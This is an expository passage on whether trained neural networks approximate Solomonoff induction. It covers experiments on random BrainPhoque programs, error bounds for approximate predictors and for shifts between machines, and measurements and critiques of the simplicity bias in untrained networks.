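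### Learning a mixture from random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs. Running random programs is enough to sample from a universal prior, though not to compute with one.

The toy machine with three programs shows why samples are enough. Out of 1,600 random programs, about 800 print only zeros, 400 alternate and 400 print coin flips. About 500 of the outputs start with 01, including all the alternating ones and a quarter of the coin flips. Of these 500, about 450 continue with a 0. A network that minimises its log loss on these samples will therefore assign probability 0.9 to a 0 after 01. This matches the mixture's forecast, though the network needn't calculate any posterior weights.

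The experiment used a small language called BrainPhoque. Its seven instructions move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, mark the start or end of a loop, or print. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and could print up to 256 symbols, so a program that needs 2,000 steps before its first symbol contributed nothing to the training data. The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. These included Transformers, the design behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

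Larger networks generally predicted the programs' output better, and all of them had a lower loss than an upper bound on the mixture's loss, calculated from the prior probability of the program that printed each sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this bound "rather loose", since other programs may print the same sequence, so a loss below it doesn't show how close the networks came to the mixture.

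In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random context trees. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for such data, which allowed an exact comparison. On sequences of 256 bits, the training length, the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched context tree weighting. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs still did well but the Transformers failed. A true mixture's regret bound holds at every length, so these Transformers had learned the mixture's forecasts only for the lengths used in training.

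The networks trained on random programs also transferred some of what they had learned to other data. Transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs transferred best to the context trees.

None of this explains why anyone should use BrainPhoque, which the researchers designed mainly to make sampling easy. The training method passes on whatever prior the language has. For example, a BrainPhoque program can print ones forever using four instructions: raise the number to 1, open a loop, print, close the loop. Suppose someone added an eighth instruction to the language that prints a hundred ones and then zeros forever. If all instructions are equally likely, a random program starts with the new instruction with probability 1/8, and with the four-instruction loop with probability 1/4,096. If we ignore all other programs,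 a well-trained network would expect a 0 after a hundred ones with probability 512/513.

Grau-Moya and colleagues recognise that their random programs may give little probability to the tasks people care about, whereas text written by people gives more weight to them. They suggest changing the distribution over programs to suit human tasks, which, as with the biased coin, keeps the prior universal under mild conditions. In BrainPhoque, one such change multiplied the share of "interesting" programs by 137. The designers have to decide what counts as interesting, so their background knowledge enters the prior through the training data.

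### Small average errors and rare tasks

A trained network only approximates the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what this does to the convergence guarantee. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which the network's total loss exceeds the exact mixture's on an average training sequence. If $\rho_t$ is the network's forecast for bit $t$, and the true source $\mu$ has weight $w$, then

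$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(\rho_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le 0.55\Big(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\Big),$$

with the constant rounded. The exact mixture's bound has only the logarithm, and was 6.9 for a weight of $2^{-20}$. If the network loses just 0.01 bits more than the mixture on average, its bound is about 5,760.

The second term is so large because training barely penalises errors on rare sequences. Suppose that only one source is likely to produce a certain opening string, and that the string has probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. We can replace the 10,485 forecasts after this string with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss and affects about one training sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. But on the rare source, all 10,485 forecasts are useless. Li and Teng use this construction to prove that, for infinitely many sources, the bound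 cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

A bad prior can do far more harm to an approximate predictor than to an exact one. Halving a source's weight adds one bit to the exact predictor's regret bound, but it can double the approximate predictor's error on that source.

The average result is much better. If we weight the sources as in training, the network's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most about $0.35\eta$, or 0.0035 in the example. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models can do badly on rare tasks but still score well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks.

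$\eta$ can even be infinite. A network that learns from finitely many sequences may give probability zero to something that never occurred in them, and its expected excess loss is then infinite. The paper avoids this by measuring the approximation in squared error instead. It leaves open what happens on sequences longer than those used in training, where the Transformers failed.

### Training on one machine and testing on another

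Li and Teng also consider a network trained on samples from one universal machine and tested on samples from another. Suppose no source's weight in the test is more than $C$ times its weight in training. The network's average squared error then exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the test by an amount of order

$$\log_2 C+C\eta.$$

If the compiler constant between the machines is $c$ bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$, for two reasons. A source's weights on the two machines can already differ by a factor of $2^c$. The weights on each machine also have to be scaled to sum to one, and the two scaling factors can differ by another $2^c$. The bound is therefore of order

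$$c+4^c\eta.$$

For an exact predictor, $\eta=0$ and only the first term remains. For an approximate one, the second term grows exponentially with the compiler constant $c$. With $c=15$, $4^c$ is about a billion, so $\eta$ must be below a billionth of a bit to keep the term under 1. With $c=1{,}000$, $4^c$ is about $10^{602}$.

Languages A and B show how this can happen. In language A, the switch from ones to zeros at step 101 has weight $2^{-20}$. A network trained on samples from A could assign probability 1/2 to each of the 10,485 bits after the switch, and this would add 0.01 bits to its average loss per sequence. In language B the switch has weight $2^{-5}$, so the same flaw affects one test sequence in 32 and adds about 328 bits to the average loss.

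The bound doesn't depend on the length of the data, so the invariance theorem still has a counterpart for trained networks. But that counterpart is useful only if the two machines are very similar or the training is almost perfect.

Designers can reduce the problem by giving important tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the excess error on that family is of order $\log_2(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare the tasks were before. With a share of 1% and $\eta=0.01$, the term $\eta/\lambda$ is 1, compared with about 10,500 for a task of weight $2^{-20}$. This works only for tasks designers know to include.

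### The prior of an untrained network

Some of the bias that helps a trained network succeed on new inputs must come from the network and the way it is trained, not only from the training data. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the no-free-lunch argument, even samples from a universal prior don't determine how a learner behaves on unseen inputs.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in small networks. Each network received seven bits and answered yes or no, so there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. The main networks had ten layers of 40 units. The researchers set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function the untrained network computed each time. The share of settings that produce a function $f$ is its prior probability $P(f)$.

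To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of bits and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier study of the same bias, describes how it works. The compressor breaks a string into "words" and stores them in a dictionary, and a repetitive string needs fewer words. If $\tilde K(f)$ is the resulting complexity, the prior obeys approximately

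$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Complicated functions therefore get very little probability each, though some simple functions may get little too.

The strength of the bias matters because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as $2^{-K/2}$, the functions of complexity 100 together get $2^{40}$ times as much as those of complexity 20.

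Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by changing the standard deviation of the random parameters. With a standard deviation of 1, the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complicated functions had most of the total probability because there were so many of them.

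The researchers then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple target functions, but both networks did poorly on very complicated ones. A learner that picked at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

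Multiplying the measured prior by a likelihood predicted well which functions training would find. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites evidence from other data and network designs that ordinary training finds functions with roughly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. This makes it reasonable to call $P(f)$ a prior. But choosing parameters at random doesn't settle which prior to use, because changing the spread of the parameters changed the result.

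### A universal bias or a particular one?

Ebtekar and colleagues count these findings among "some indications" that modern networks have a universal bias, like that of their predictor with access to background information. They also cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that a narrow network can also compute, much as short programs get extra weight from the bits they don't use. Narrow networks resemble short programs because they can encode small logical circuits. But Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias favours all short programs, or what it means for practical training methods.

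Sterkenburg had criticised such readings six months earlier, in response to Mingard and colleagues. They see a qualitative similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction, in that both keep all hypotheses and strongly prefer simple ones. Sterkenburg agrees that the measured bias is interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that it helps to call it a proxy for "the" universal prior, since any prior favours simplicity by some measure. The experiments identify one bias, related to one kind of compression, and this "can only be a starting point". Researchers still have to explain which kinds of data suit the bias and why real data so often do.

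The choice of complexity measure supports this criticism. Lempel-Ziv compression finds repeated strings, but a string such as a million binary digits of pi can have a short program without repeating itself. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that a compressor can favor statistically simple strings without approximating Kolmogorov complexity, and that low prediction loss doesn't show that a network weights programs by $2^{-|p|}$.

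Mingard and colleagues reply in part that other complexity measures give similar results, including one in the 2018 study that counts the operations in a simplified logical formula for the function. This agreement makes the finding less likely to be an artefact of Lempel-Ziv compression. However, a string of 128 bits is shorter than many compilers, so experiments of this size can't show that networks favour short programs in general.

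A mathematical result connects the two kinds of simplicity, but only in one direction. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove that Solomonoff's predictor loses at most a constant number of bits more than exact Bayesian learning with any model that has continuous parameters, a computable prior over them, and forecasts that never rule out any outcome. For independent observations, and under further technical conditions, the predictor's total loss after $n$ observations exceeds that of the best parameter setting by at most about $\lambda\log_2 n$ bits, where $\lambda$ is the model's *learning coefficient*, a measure of its effective number of parameters. If $\lambda$ is 50, each doubling of the data adds 50 bits to the bound.

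So Solomonoff's predictor can also learn whatever such a model can learn from little data, apart from the constant. The converse doesn't follow, because a short program can produce the output of a pseudorandom generator, but a network trained on that output may never do better than guessing.

Even if the bias favoured short programs on some ordinary machine, that would not justify it. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection to Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that networks generalize because both they and real-world data tend toward low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what this complexity is relative to, and why. They add that their earlier argument about learning from past problems also applies to any appeal to the networks' success.
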